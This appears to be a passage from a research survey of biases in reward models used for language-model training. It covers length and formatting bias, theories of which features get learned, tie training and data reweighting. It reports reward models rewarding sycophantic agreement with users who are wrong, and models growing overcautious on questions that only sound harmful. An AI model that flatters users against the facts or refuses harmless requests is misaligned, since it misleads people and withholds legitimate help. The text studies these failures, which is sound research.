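| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

All four recent models penalise wordiness. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that they overcorrected. DeBERTa, by contrast, strongly prefers long answers. It chose the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was wordy, but did no better than chance when the solution was concise.

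The correlation between length and score can also be misleading for the recent models. On RewardBench 2, the models that penalise a wordy maths solution give higher scores to longer responses overall, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47.

The correction seems to do little harm. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after correcting for length, and stayed at 70.1% after correcting for hedging. In a test closer to real use, each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a maths problem. The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of that improvement came from DeBERTa. The other four models hardly changed, perhaps because length already had little influence on their choices.

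The correction was less successful with the position of the correct option in a list. On multiple-choice maths questions, it reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama-8B's barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.7.

### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models gave agreeing answers the higher score on 24% to 63% of questions, depending on the model. When it was right, they did so on 60% to 99.6%. DeBERTa's rate was about the same in both cases. Skywork-Qwen-8B, which favored wrong suggestions least often of the five models, still favored right ones 96% of the time.

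The linear correction did not fix this. On BigBench, a collection of reasoning tasks, it reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced agreement from 57.0% to 16.8% when the user was right and the model had been wrong. On maths questions, it raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%, and reduced agreement from 96.3% to 27.6% when the user was right and the model had been wrong.

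Fein and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a complex bias, mixed with useful signals. The earlier example of agreeing only when the user is right suggests a more specific interpretation, because the reward there depends on agreement and the user's correctness together. The correction subtracts only agreement, so it lowers the score of both good and bad agreement and doesn't teach the model when the user is right.

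In another test that supports this, Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the final-layer representation to tell wrong agreement from right agreement. The classifiers' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Fein and colleagues take this to mean that both kinds of agreement share a direction in that representation. If so, the networks represent agreement much more clearly than whether the agreement is right.

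Other studies use "sycophancy" to mean different things. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, the sycophantic answers praise the user's question without necessarily getting any fact wrong, and reward models favored them no more than people did. General-purpose language models asked to judge the same pairs of answers showed a much stronger bias, choosing the flattering one about 75% to 85% of the time.

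Verhoeven and colleagues labelled responses for sycophantic traits and found that these traits contributed very little to reward models' behaviour on either dataset. The models rewarded one trait, accepting the user's framing without question, less strongly than people did, which is the opposite of the usual concern that reward models over-reward sycophancy. They did markedly worse on new comparisons where only the preferred answer had this trait. A small language model assigned the labels, so labelling errors may have hidden some effects.

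### Is a removable bias an easy one to learn?

Fein and colleagues divide biases into simple ones, which a linear correction can reduce (length, hedging and position), and complex ones, which are harder to correct this way (sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular language models). This split may not measure how hard each feature is to learn. However, the theory does predict that a reward model needs relatively few comparisons to find a feature that lies along one direction if the reward rises or falls along it, because the feature then has an information exponent of 1.

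The classifiers partly support the idea. They separated wordy from concise solutions with an AUC of at least 0.996 in the four recent models and 0.84 in DeBERTa. After the researchers removed one direction, new classifiers reached AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.77. The highest was for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, which suggests that this small model encodes length in several directions.

But the two groups overlap. The AUC for position was about 0.65 in DeBERTa and Skywork-Llama-8B, no higher than for style, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.85 across the five models. Removing one direction lowered the AUC for style to about 0.53 in four of the five models, much as it did for the supposedly simple features.

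The comparison between length and sycophancy is also uneven, because a classifier can recognise a wordy solution without assessing whether it is correct, but separating right agreement from wrong agreement requires the answer to the question. A fair comparison would pair the length test with one that separates agreement from disagreement, or the sycophancy test with one that separates useful length from padding.

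Ease of separation also doesn't predict the size of a bias. DeBERTa has the lowest AUC for length but by far the largest length bias. Skywork-Llama-8B separates wordy and concise solutions almost perfectly but has the smallest bias of the five models. The models had different training data, so these results don't refute the idea that models give more weight to available features. But researchers can infer little from a clear length direction about how much weight length will get, or whether that weight will be positive or negative.

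The most serious problem for prediction is that all of these measurements come from finished reward models, and reward training may have created or sharpened the directions. Applying the same classifiers to the base model, before reward training, could produce a forecast. The forecast would be better if the researchers reported how many examples a classifier needs, as Lovering and colleagues did, because AUC can't be used to rank easily separated features that all score 1.00.

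### Surface signals in a benchmark

Several of these studies use a RewardBench benchmark to check that a correction did no damage, so it matters which features the benchmark's labels track. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) audits RewardBench 2 with a method designed for text classifiers. A language model is given examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The method keeps a pattern only if it predicts the labels in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

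Surface signals correlated with the labels in five of the benchmark's six sections. In the safety section, an apologetic refusal predicted the label perfectly whenever it occurred, with an odds ratio of 161. In the section on staying focused, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved features such as length and formatting, and they marked the rejected answer. Factuality labels correlated with markdown headings, and maths labels with an opening phrase that sounded like a teacher. Length had an odds ratio of 2.0 even in the ties section, which is designed to have neutral labels. The section on following precise instructions showed no surface signals among 95 candidate patterns.

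The audit did not test any reward models, so it shows only that the signals are present. A refusal may also be exactly what a safety label should reward. But the results weaken the benchmark as a check, because reducing a model's preference for length could raise its score in the focus section without making it better at identifying what the user asked.

The same paper shows that a pattern's presence in the labels is not enough to predict whether a model will use it. Ravuru and Srivastava applied their method to classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They removed each pattern from real examples while keeping the meaning, then checked whether the prediction changed. One pattern had an odds ratio of 10 in the data, but neither of the two networks they tested relied on it. Three others affected BERT but not RoBERTa, a similar network with more thorough pretraining,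 although both had learned from the same labels. The pretrained network therefore influenced which signals the classifier used, as the theory of availability predicts.

Pairs of answers that set style against correctness measure a reward model's priorities more directly. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports results for three grades of pairs, including easy pairs, where the better answer also has the more elaborate style, and hard pairs, where the worse answer does. An ordinary reward model chose the better answer in 87.6% of easy pairs but only 42.0% of hard ones, so style often outweighed correctness. This is more weight than people want style to have, though the training labels may have encouraged it.

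Correcting for length alone reversed the problem. Accuracy rose to 72.0% on hard pairs but fell to 46.3% on easy ones, and the RewardBench 2 score dropped from 74.0% to 64.6%. This result comes from a single training run, but it resembles the overcorrection in Fein and colleagues' recent models.

A reward model that seems to respond to length may actually be responding to something else. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) tested a reward model on computer code. The model scored code lower when the researchers added a bare comment and higher when they added a docstring, a formal description of what a function does. The two additions can be equally long, so adjusting for length can't account for the difference. An adjustment that used several features of the format did better. A docstring may be a sign of good code or just part of how good code usually looks, and we can't tell which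 from the scores.

### How well the theories fit

The linear theory's most successful prediction is the direction of a bias. In this theory, the sign of a surface feature's weight depends on the comparisons, so reward models don't inevitably favour length. The recent models in Fein and colleagues' study, whose developers had curated the data against long answers, penalise wordiness. Bharadwaj and colleagues' added comparisons lowered the weight on every feature, including features whose weight was already about right.

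The evidence that reward models give too much weight to features that are easy to extract is weaker. Length is one such feature and often dominates a reward model's scores, but these studies don't show that its weight exceeds what the labels justify. Vagueness is the clearest case of a feature with too much weight, but a theory of easy shortcuts would not have predicted it, because recognising a vague answer requires some understanding of what a specific one would contain.

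Sycophancy also fits that theory badly. If agreement were a surface feature like length, reward models should overrate it and a linear correction should remove the problem. But they liked flattering answers about as much as people did, and the correction removed useful agreement along with the harmful kind. The theory of hard directions fits better. Reward models accepted 24% to 63% of wrong suggestions, whereas a model that had learned only agreement would accept all of them and one that had learned the full rule would accept none. This suggests that reward models have learned part of the rule, as the staircase from agreement to correctness would predict if training stopped partway. But the rates fit other explanations equally well, including that annotators sometimes failed to notice that the user was wrong.

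None of these studies measures the order in which a reward model learns features. Singhal and colleagues came closest, but they left out the first pass through the data because it was noisy, and averaged the rest. The theories predict the largest differences between features during the first pass, and some developers train for only one pass. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models reached their best accuracy on new comparisons after one pass, but the researchers analysed models trained for three passes to study memorisation. The other experiments tested finished models.

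Researchers could test whether a reward model learns length before honesty by saving it every few hundred comparisons during the first pass through the data and recording the score gap on pairs that differ only in length, structure, vagueness or correctness. Christian and colleagues tracked how Gemma's and Llama's leanings towards "love" and "freedom" changed during training, which shows that such tracking is practical. But the difference they tracked was there at the start, so their results can't show whether a model learns length before honesty.

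## Whether reward models learn the value behind a choice

A reward model that gave length exactly the right weight could still miss the reason for people's choices. Suppose a patient always picks doctors who explain the treatment options carefully, and these doctors all happen to be family doctors. The patient may value having a say in their own care or may like family doctors, and the choices fit both explanations equally well. To find out which is right, one would have to offer the patient a choice between a specialist who explains the options carefully and a family doctor who doesn't.

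### When a value and a habit predict the same choices

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test. It combines 11 values, including honesty, justice and avoiding harm, with 20 shallow preferences, such as whether an AI assistant uses formal or informal address. A simulated user repeatedly chooses between two assistants, and the preferred value always comes with the same shallow preference. In one example, the user picks a legal assistant that avoids harm and sends frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and reports only when necessary. A language model reads up to 40 of these choices, then predicts which assistant the user would choose if the pairing were reversed, so that one avoids harm but reports only when necessary and the other corrects past errors and sends frequent updates.

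The generalisation rate is the share of predictions that follow the value. Guessing gives 0.5. The nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5.

| Model family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.35 (nano) | 0.23 (mini) | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 (mini) | – | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.34 (Lite) | – | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 | 0.37 (8B) | – | 0.24 (70B) |

These are general-purpose language models, not trained reward models. They saw the choices in a prompt and their weights stayed fixed, so the benchmark can't show what a reward model would learn from the same comparisons. It is closer to a measure of availability, because it shows which of two equally predictive explanations a language model picks up. The leaning may carry over to reward models built from these models, but Ashkinaze and colleagues leave that test to future work. The models also date from 2024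 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The examples give no reason to prefer either explanation, so a rate below 0.5 isn't an error in the ordinary sense. In the linear theory of reward models, a small difference in availability could produce such a rate. Suppose that in every training comparison the preferred response is ahead by 1 on the value and by a on the shallow preference, where a depends on how the network scales it. Training from zero gives the two features weights in the ratio 1 to a. When the test reverses the pairing, the response with the preferred value leads by an amount proportional to 1 − a². The model therefore follows the value every time if a is 0.9 and never if a is 1.1. A rate of 0.30 could mean that the shallow preference was slightly more available in 70% of cases. In this theory, adding examples of the same kind doesn't change which feature wins, and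 the rate barely moved between the fewest examples (0.31) and the most (0.30).

But ambiguity doesn't explain everything. Telling the models to follow the user's underlying values over shallow preferences raised the average only to 0.33, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. Yet when Ashkinaze and colleagues named the value a user cared about, models picked the matching assistant 95% of the time. The models could apply a value they were given but had trouble inferring one from the user's choices.

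People might also have trouble identifying the value behind a choice. In the legal example, both assistants deal with mistakes, one before they happen and one afterwards, while the frequency of updates is easy to see and a client could reasonably care about it. Participants in the benchmark's human checks always knew which values were involved, so there is no human score to compare with 0.30.

### Picking the answer that fits a person

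*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two trained reward models from the Skywork series and four general-purpose language models acting as judges. Each model received a description of a user and two answers to a question, and had to pick the answer the user would prefer. The descriptions combined the values of real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll, with style preferences, such as long or short answers and a warm or cold tone.

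A full description contained about 200 statements about values and four about style. Given the full description, the best model picked the right answer about 75% of the time. Given only the relevant statements, it was right more than 99% of the time, partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had made every such choice correctly. The lower accuracy with the full description suggests that the main difficulty is finding the relevant statement among the 200.

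Some pairs compared an answer that fit the user's values but had the wrong style with one that had the right style but fit the values less well. Without instructions about which mattered more, all six models chose style more often, about two times in three on average, a gap of 33 percentage points. The gap was largest, at 47 points, for the Skywork reward model built from Qwen. The preference for style remained when the researchers cut the description to four statements about values and four about style, so a long list of values was not the only cause.

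The number of interacting features can't explain this preference, because whether an answer suits a user's values and whether its style suits them are both two-way interactions between the user and the answer. A more likely reason is that a network can recognise a short answer more easily than one that takes a secular view of family life. The Skywork models' reward training also probably included no user descriptions, so the comparisons contained no evidence about how to use one. *EVALUESTEER* is therefore better evidence about whether reward models can follow a description than about which values they learn from comparisons.

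### What fifteen million votes change

The largest experiment of this kind found that scaling up preference data does not mainly reinforce length and formatting, even though more comparisons from the same source can't remove a bias in that source. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They used each comparison only once. The preferred answer in each comparison was the one with more net votes from the site's users.

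The researchers tracked the loss on 12 sets of test comparisons. Three were adversarial, pairing a good answer with one that reads well but contains a factual error or misses the question. Loss on these fell steadily with more data at every model size. Six had objectively correct answers, in areas such as code, mathematics and science. The 72B model improved on all six, the 7B model on only some, and the 1.5B model on none. The last three recorded the subjective preferences of Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4. Loss on these soon levelled off or rose, and the 72B model did no better than the 7B one.

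The models relied less on style as they grew and trained on more data, with their choices becoming less correlated with length and formatting. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% when the preferred answer was longer and 57% when it was shorter. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second rose with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

These accuracies come closer to measuring the order of learning than the studies of finished reward models do. They fit the theory of gradient starvation, in which, once a model uses length, much of the remaining gradient comes from comparisons won by the shorter answer. But the model can't have been using length alone even at the first measurement, or the accuracies would have been 100% and 0%.

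Wang and colleagues conclude that their early models relied too much on style, because the models' choices correlated with style more strongly than people's did. That is weak evidence of over-reliance, since even a model that gave length the right weight would follow it more consistently than people do. The later fall in correlation is more informative, because it means that the models came to base their choices on other features too.

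The result is compatible with the linear theory, in which length keeps a weight only if it still helps predict the labels after the model has used everything else. On StackExchange, length is only weakly related to votes, and a large network with enough data can find better predictors. But most developers have far less data. The preference datasets that Wang and colleagues used for later fine-tuning had between 7,000 and 800,000 comparisons, so a reward model trained on one of them may still rely heavily on length when training ends.

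At about 12.6 million comparisons, the 72B model's loss dropped suddenly and its gradients briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a more general representation of preferences. The theory of hard directions predicts sudden drops when a network finds a new direction after a long search. But this drop happened once, in one training run, and nobody identified what the model had learned.

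### Why the subjective tests stayed flat

Wang and colleagues attribute the flat subjective results to a conflict over style. Their models became more neutral about length, while some of the judges preferred longer answers, so the models lost points even if they had become better at recognising useful answers. To check this, they added length and formatting to the reward model's score, with weights fitted to each test. The 72B model then did better than the 7B model on the two tests with human judges, so style had hidden some of the benefit of size. More data still brought no improvement, which they leave as an open question. They suspect that their models also conflict with the judges on dimensions other than style.

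This explanation does not easily account for the results on the trained annotators' comparisons. Those results were also flat, even though adjusting for style barely changed them.

Disagreement between people also limits how low any model's loss can go. If 65% of people prefer one answer in a typical pair, even a perfect model has a loss of about 0.65, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A model that quickly learned the obvious preferences would have little room left to improve.

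But the models had not reached that limit. A 7B model trained on 800,000 StackExchange comparisons agreed with Chatbot Arena users 62.8% of the time, while a 7B model trained on about as many comparisons from a general preference dataset agreed with them 65.5% of the time. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics site did as well as the one trained on all of its sites (62.9%). Perhaps both StackExchange models learned what makes an answer good in general, but not what people want from a conversation, because technical votes contain little evidence about that.

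Training on StackExchange still helped with subjective preferences after further training. When the researchers fine-tuned a 72B model on 7,000 ordinary preference comparisons, it agreed with Chatbot Arena users 65.5% of the time if it had first trained on StackExchange and 62.2% if it had not.

### Four reasons a value might be hard to learn

The results of these benchmarks allow a rough comparison of values that are hard to check, dependent on context, contested or rare, though the benchmarks weren't designed for this.

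Reward models can get much better with scale at learning values that are hard to check. Finding a bug or a wrong step in a proof takes effort, and the 72B model kept getting better at it although its only labels were votes. StackExchange users have a reason to check answers, since they may want to run the code, so their votes probably contain more evidence of correctness than a hurried annotator's choices. A large network can apparently learn such a value when the labels contain evidence of it, but the network's size doesn't help if the annotators skim.

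The results were worse for a value that depends on context. Wang and colleagues' safety tests include questions that only sound harmful, such as one about weapons in a video game. The models became good at handling harmful requests, but late in training their loss rose on the harmless ones. They seem to have learned caution without learning where it applies, just as a model can learn to agree with users even when they are wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that some of these questions do carry a risk because an answer about a game might also apply to real weapons.

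Reward models often favor one side on contested values. When Ghate and colleagues removed the user descriptions, the six models largely favored answers that gave little importance to God, national pride and respect for authority. They differed from one another on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. Some of these leanings may come from pretraining, which Christian and colleagues found to be the source of others. But when the models were given descriptions, they were only 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate for users with secular values, so the leanings did little to stop them from following a description.

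Rarity is harder to assess, because none of these benchmarks varied how often a value appeared in training. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, come closer by analysing direct preference optimisation on data with equally many examples of each of K concepts. If the network represents the concepts in perpendicular directions, examples of one don't help with another, so the margin by which the model favours the right answer grows K times more slowly than with a single concept. When they trained Llama 2 on 1 to 16 personality traits and beliefs, the margin did grow more slowly as the number rose. By the same reasoning, a model should initially learn a value that matters in 2% of comparisons at about 2% of the speed it would if the value mattered in all of them. The theorem supports the trend but not precise forecasts, because in its simplest form, its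 bound on the error rate stays above 100% until there are more than five billion examples per concept.

The Deep Value Benchmark suggests that a value nearly everyone shares can still be hard to infer from choices. The generalisation rate was highest for tradition (0.51) and universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare (0.42), and lowest for honesty and self-improvement. Models did better with values that they themselves rated as less widely held and easier to distinguish from other values. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

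### Ranking named values before training

Few studies seem to have ranked specific values by difficulty and compared the ranking with a quantity from theory. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, come closest. For each of many traits and beliefs, the dataset they used has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. They used direct preference optimisation to train Llama 2 7B to answer yes when asked if it would say a fitting statement, and no when asked about the others. Before training, they averaged the model's final-layer representations of the fitting statements and subtracted the average for the others. The length of this difference, b, is the *preference distinguishability*.

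The first training step moves the output weights along b, so the average improvement is proportional to the square of b's length. If the model learns several behaviours at once, the step follows the average of their differences, b̄, and behaviour i improves in proportion to b̄·bᵢ. Suppose two behaviours have perpendicular differences with lengths of 3 and 1. Then b̄·b₁ is 4.5 and b̄·b₂ is 0.5, so the more distinguishable behaviour initially improves nine times as fast.

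Im and Li compared five behaviours, listed here from least to most distinguishable: belief in average utilitarianism, willingness to build an AI with different goals, wanting to keep options open, not wanting one's memory erased, and belief in Buddhism. The loss fell faster for the more distinguishable behaviours, whether Im and Li trained only the last layer or the whole network. They found a similar pattern in a second model, Mistral 7B. When they trained on two behaviours together, pairs with a larger difference in predicted priority also had a larger difference in how fast the loss fell.

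This is close to a real prediction, because distinguishability can be measured before training and the order could have turned out differently. But Im and Li present the pattern in the five behaviours before the theorem that formalises it, so the tests on pairs and on Mistral are better evidence. The task also leaves out most of what makes values hard for reward models to learn. It has no hurried annotators or incorrect labels, and no surface feature competes with the trait. The result is about how fast a model learns, not whether it ends up with the right weight.

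Researchers could run the same test on a reward model, using pairs of answers that differ mainly in honesty, tact or length. The theory accounts for the direction of each difference as well as its size, so it could also predict which of these features will make each other slower to learn.

### Did the annotators hold the value?

If a reward model picks the honest answer in only half of a benchmark's pairs, we can't tell why from the score alone. Training may have failed to pick up the annotators' preference for honesty, or the annotators may have overlooked the dishonesty, or noticed it and not minded.

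Ghate and colleagues, for example, found a secular lean. They put the line between traditional and secular values near the middle of the survey's respondents, so a reward model that represented those respondents should have no strong lean. But if most of the people who labelled the training data were secular, the reward models may have learned their preferences correctly. In *WorldPM*, if StackExchange users like concise answers, a model that learns this from them will lose points on a test whose judges like long ones.

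Developers could separate these explanations by showing the benchmark's pairs to the people who labelled the training data, with and without their usual time limit. Annotators who still reject the benchmark's correct answer after careful thought don't share the value behind it. If they accept it only when they have more time, the training labels probably contain too little evidence of the value. If they choose it even in a hurry but the reward model doesn't, the cause is probably the training itself or too few comparisons in which the value matters.

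An overall score also doesn't show which mistakes do damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* notes that ranking accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful, and that it often correlates poorly with how well a language model performs after RLHF. The paper's alternative scores account for how much a wrong ranking would harm the language model's training. They usually correlated better with performance, though sometimes still weakly.

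## Whether changing the data changes what is learned as predicted

If a reward model's weight on length comes from certain averages in the comparisons, then changing those averages should change the weight by an amount that researchers can calculate beforehand. Such an experiment tests a theory better than finding another length-biased reward model, because the calculation can turn out to be wrong. A smaller bias is weak support on its own, since almost any theory implies that training against a bias will reduce it. How much the bias changes, and what else changes with it, is more informative.

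### What ties do

Moya and colleagues derived a remedy called tie training from their theory of mean bias and correlation leakage. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature, such as two equally honest answers of different lengths. For training, either response is equally likely to be labeled as preferred.

The longer answer wins half of the ties, so they add nothing to the average difference μ. But they add to Σ along length, because the two answers differ in length whichever one wins. Scoring the longer answer higher lowers the loss a little on half of the ties and raises it more on the other half, so any weight on length, positive or negative, raises the overall loss on ties. Ties therefore add curvature along length but not along honesty, because the two answers are equally honest.

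Let α be the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data, v the average squared difference in length in those comparisons, and v′ the same average in the ties. If length varies independently of honesty, ties multiply its weight by

αv/(αv + (1 − α)v′).

If half of the training data are ties and v′ equals v, length's weight in the earlier example with mean bias only falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and honesty's stays at 0.40. In the example with leakage only, the same ties move length's weight from −0.27 to −0.11 and lower honesty's from 0.53 to 0.46, closer to the 0.40 it would have if the model ignored length.

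With a single spurious feature, ties shrink its weight towards zero, whether the weight is positive or negative, and never reverse its sign. But Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited comparisons lower a feature's weight even if it is already right. Ties can also do harm if the tied options differ in a feature that people want, because the ties shrink that feature's weight too.

### From simulated features to a language model

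Moya and colleagues first tested the formula on simulated data for a linear model. The spurious features varied five times as much in the ties as in ordinary comparisons. The formula predicts that spurious weights will fall to 64% of their original size if 10% of the data are ties, and to 17% if half are. The trained weights matched these predictions. The formula also held for near-ties, in which the two responses differ slightly in true quality, once it allowed for that difference.

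This is strictly a forecast, because α, v and v′ are all properties of the data. But the researchers built the data to fit the theory, with known spurious features and small score gaps. When the gaps were larger, the theory underestimated how much weight spurious features get without ties. Moya and colleagues restored the agreement by replacing the 1/4 in the small-gap approximation with the average of p(1 − p) in the trained model. This correction requires the trained model, so it can explain the error only after training.

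The second test used the neural network that had relied heavily on a shortcut. Its inputs were a scrambled mixture of causal and spurious features, so nobody could measure a weight on the shortcut directly, and the formula no longer gave a number to check. The theory predicted only that ties would reduce reliance on the shortcut, and they did. On data where the shortcut's correlation was reversed, ties raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70%. But a large bias remained, with the network still about 45 percentage points more accurate when the shortcut agreed with quality than when it didn't, compared with 70 points without ties. In small datasets, ties made little visible difference because sampling error dominates there, as the theory also predicts.

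Finally, they trained a language model to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and three other attributes were only correlated with quality. The ties were pairs of almost equally good hotels that differed as much as possible in those five attributes.

| Test data | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|
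| Same correlations as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Correlations removed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Correlations reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Ties clearly helped, but with ties the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. This is odd because in a linear model with one spurious feature, reversing a correlation should hurt at least as much as removing it. The effects of the five attributes may partly cancel when they all follow quality and add up to noise when they don't. The theory predicted a curve for the linear simulations but only the direction of the effect for the language model. Moya and colleagues leave tests on natural preference data to later work.

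### The effect of one tie

In October 2026, *Selective Tie Learning* predicted how much each tie would help. It measures a model's reliance on spurious features by the average square of their contribution to score gaps. A tie's *influence* is the predicted fall in this measure from adding the tie to the training data as one extra comparison.

A tie's influence has two parts. The first is how hard it pushes on the weights, which is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the model's current scores for the two equally good responses. If m is zero, the tie doesn't push on the weights at all. A gap of 2 produces a push about eight times as strong as a gap of 0.2. The second part is whether the push, after all the other weights have readjusted, reduces or increases the model's reliance on spurious features. Some ties are therefore harmful, even though the responses in them are equally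 good.

The researchers tested the theory's predictions in a log-linear model with ten core and ten spurious features, adding one tie at a time and retraining. The predicted changes had an overall error of 4.2%. Their direction was right for 99.8% of the ties, including every tie predicted to be harmful.

This is the closest agreement between theory and experiment in this area, but also one of the easiest to get. One comparison among thousands barely changes the weights, and a linear approximation is almost certain to work for such a small change. The calculation also starts from a model already trained on the ordinary comparisons, so it predicts how that model's bias will respond to new data, but not which bias the model will learn in the first place.

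For neural networks, the researchers tested only whether ties with high predicted influence, or ties chosen by a simpler rule, work better than randomly chosen ones. The simpler rule picks the ties with the largest score gaps, a choice theory supports when only the gaps are known. On a version of the hotel task with reversed correlations, a language model trained with 500 ties chosen by this rule was 92.1% accurate, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. On a task where the better answer usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in testing, the accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%.

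These gains confirm that the ranking is useful, but not that the predicted effect of any single tie is accurate. On the emoji task, the rule that takes less compute did better than the influence estimate, although influence is the better guide in theory. This may be because the estimate for language models involves several approximations.

### A hundred biased comparisons

The opposite experiment is to add comparisons in which a surface feature always wins. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started from about 71,600 comparisons and removed every one that contained the format they were studying. They then added a few pairs of responses that were identical except for bold text or a list, with the formatted version always preferred. They trained each reward model for a single pass and tested it on 200 new pairs of the same kind. The table shows how often the formatted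 version won.

| Share of biased comparisons | Approximate number | Bold text wins | List wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | – | 79.5% |

The linear theory explains why so few comparisons can matter. Suppose bold text appears in a share c of comparisons, always in the preferred response only. If its presence counts as a difference of 1, both μ and Σ equal c along this direction, and the final weight, 2μ/Σ, is 2 however small c is. The share affects only the speed of learning, since the weight at training time t is 2(1 − exp(−ct/4)). Under the exact loss, the weight would keep growing, because bold text never appears in a rejected response.

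After a fixed amount of training, the bias should therefore rise quickly with the first biased comparisons and then level off. The results for lists fit this pattern, but the preference for bold text rose slowly at first, then jumped by 22 points between 250 and 500 comparisons. Sampling error in a test of 200 pairs is about 3 points, so chance might explain the smaller steps but not that jump. Zhang and colleagues did not predict either curve, so even the match for lists is an explanation after the fact.

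The first row is also relevant to the theory of coverage. A reward model can keep a preference from pretraining even when every comparison that contains the format is removed. Zhang and colleagues still found a 57.5% preference for bold text after removal, though this is only about two standard errors above 50%. Ties should work better than removal here, because they provide evidence that the format doesn't matter.

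### Reweighting the comparisons

Developers can also keep the same comparisons and change how much weight each one gets. *Patterning in Practice*, published in September 2026, does this with *susceptibilities*, which predict how a model's loss on a set of test pairs will change if one training comparison gets more weight.

The researchers trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 comparisons, then sampled many slightly altered copies of it that still fitted the data well. They tested the copies on hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. If copies with a lower loss on a training comparison also tend to have a lower loss on hard pairs, giving that comparison more weight should lower the loss on hard pairs. This predicted effect, called the susceptibility, is minus the covariance between the two losses across the copies.

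*Patterning* does the calculation in reverse, starting from the desired change in test losses and solving for the smallest change in the comparisons' weights that should achieve it. The researchers aimed for a higher loss on easy pairs, where style favours the better answer, and a lower loss on hard ones. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the roughly 5% of comparisons that received a negative weight.

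After retraining, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy ones, as intended. Overall accuracy hardly changed (66.9% to 66.4%), so the new model relied less on style without becoming better at judging answers. The researchers chose the target and the strength of the reweighting by trying several settings on the same benchmark, so the result is weaker evidence for the theory than if they had tried only one.

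The sizes of the changes did not match those requested. A second version set separate targets for each subject, with the largest requested shift for computer code and one of the smallest for mathematics. Accuracy on hard pairs rose by 2.1 points for code and 22.7 for mathematics. Accuracy need not track loss exactly, but this is nearly the reverse of the requested order. The researchers say that the requested shifts were too large for a linear approximation, and that the theory can be used to choose the direction of the intervention but not to guarantee its effect at this strength.

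The first version also had a side effect that nobody had predicted. Some of the safety questions only sound dangerous and should be answered. On the easy pairs of this kind, accuracy fell by 44.1 points. The researchers suspected that the cause was the low weight given to 2,112 training comparisons in which a full answer had beaten a much shorter refusal. The reweighting had cut their average weight to 0.27, apparently in part because the preferred answers were long. The researchers predicted that restoring the weight to 1 would undo the damage. In the next training run, this change reduced the fall to 13.3 points and left the gain on hard pairs intact. The researchers explained the failure only after it happened, but they made their prediction before the next run, and it was mostly right.

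The same weights, computed on Gemma 2 9B, raised accuracy on hard pairs by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. The comparisons and weights were identical, so the effect of changing the data must also depend on the network.

### When the bias moves elsewhere

Tied pairs directly affect only the weights of features that differ between the two responses. Suppose length and list formatting each have a weight of 0.20, have a correlation of 0.5, and vary independently of honesty. If ties that differ only in length reduce its weight to 0.05, the linear theory predicts that formatting's weight will rise to 0.275, because formatting is correlated with length and will explain some of the preferences that length used to explain. A test that measured only length's weight would count the change as a success and miss the increase in formatting's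 weight.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study a related problem in policy training, where removing the reward for one feature can make the policy change another. They prove that developers can't detect this from scores on a fixed set of test responses, even if they know the true quality of every response.

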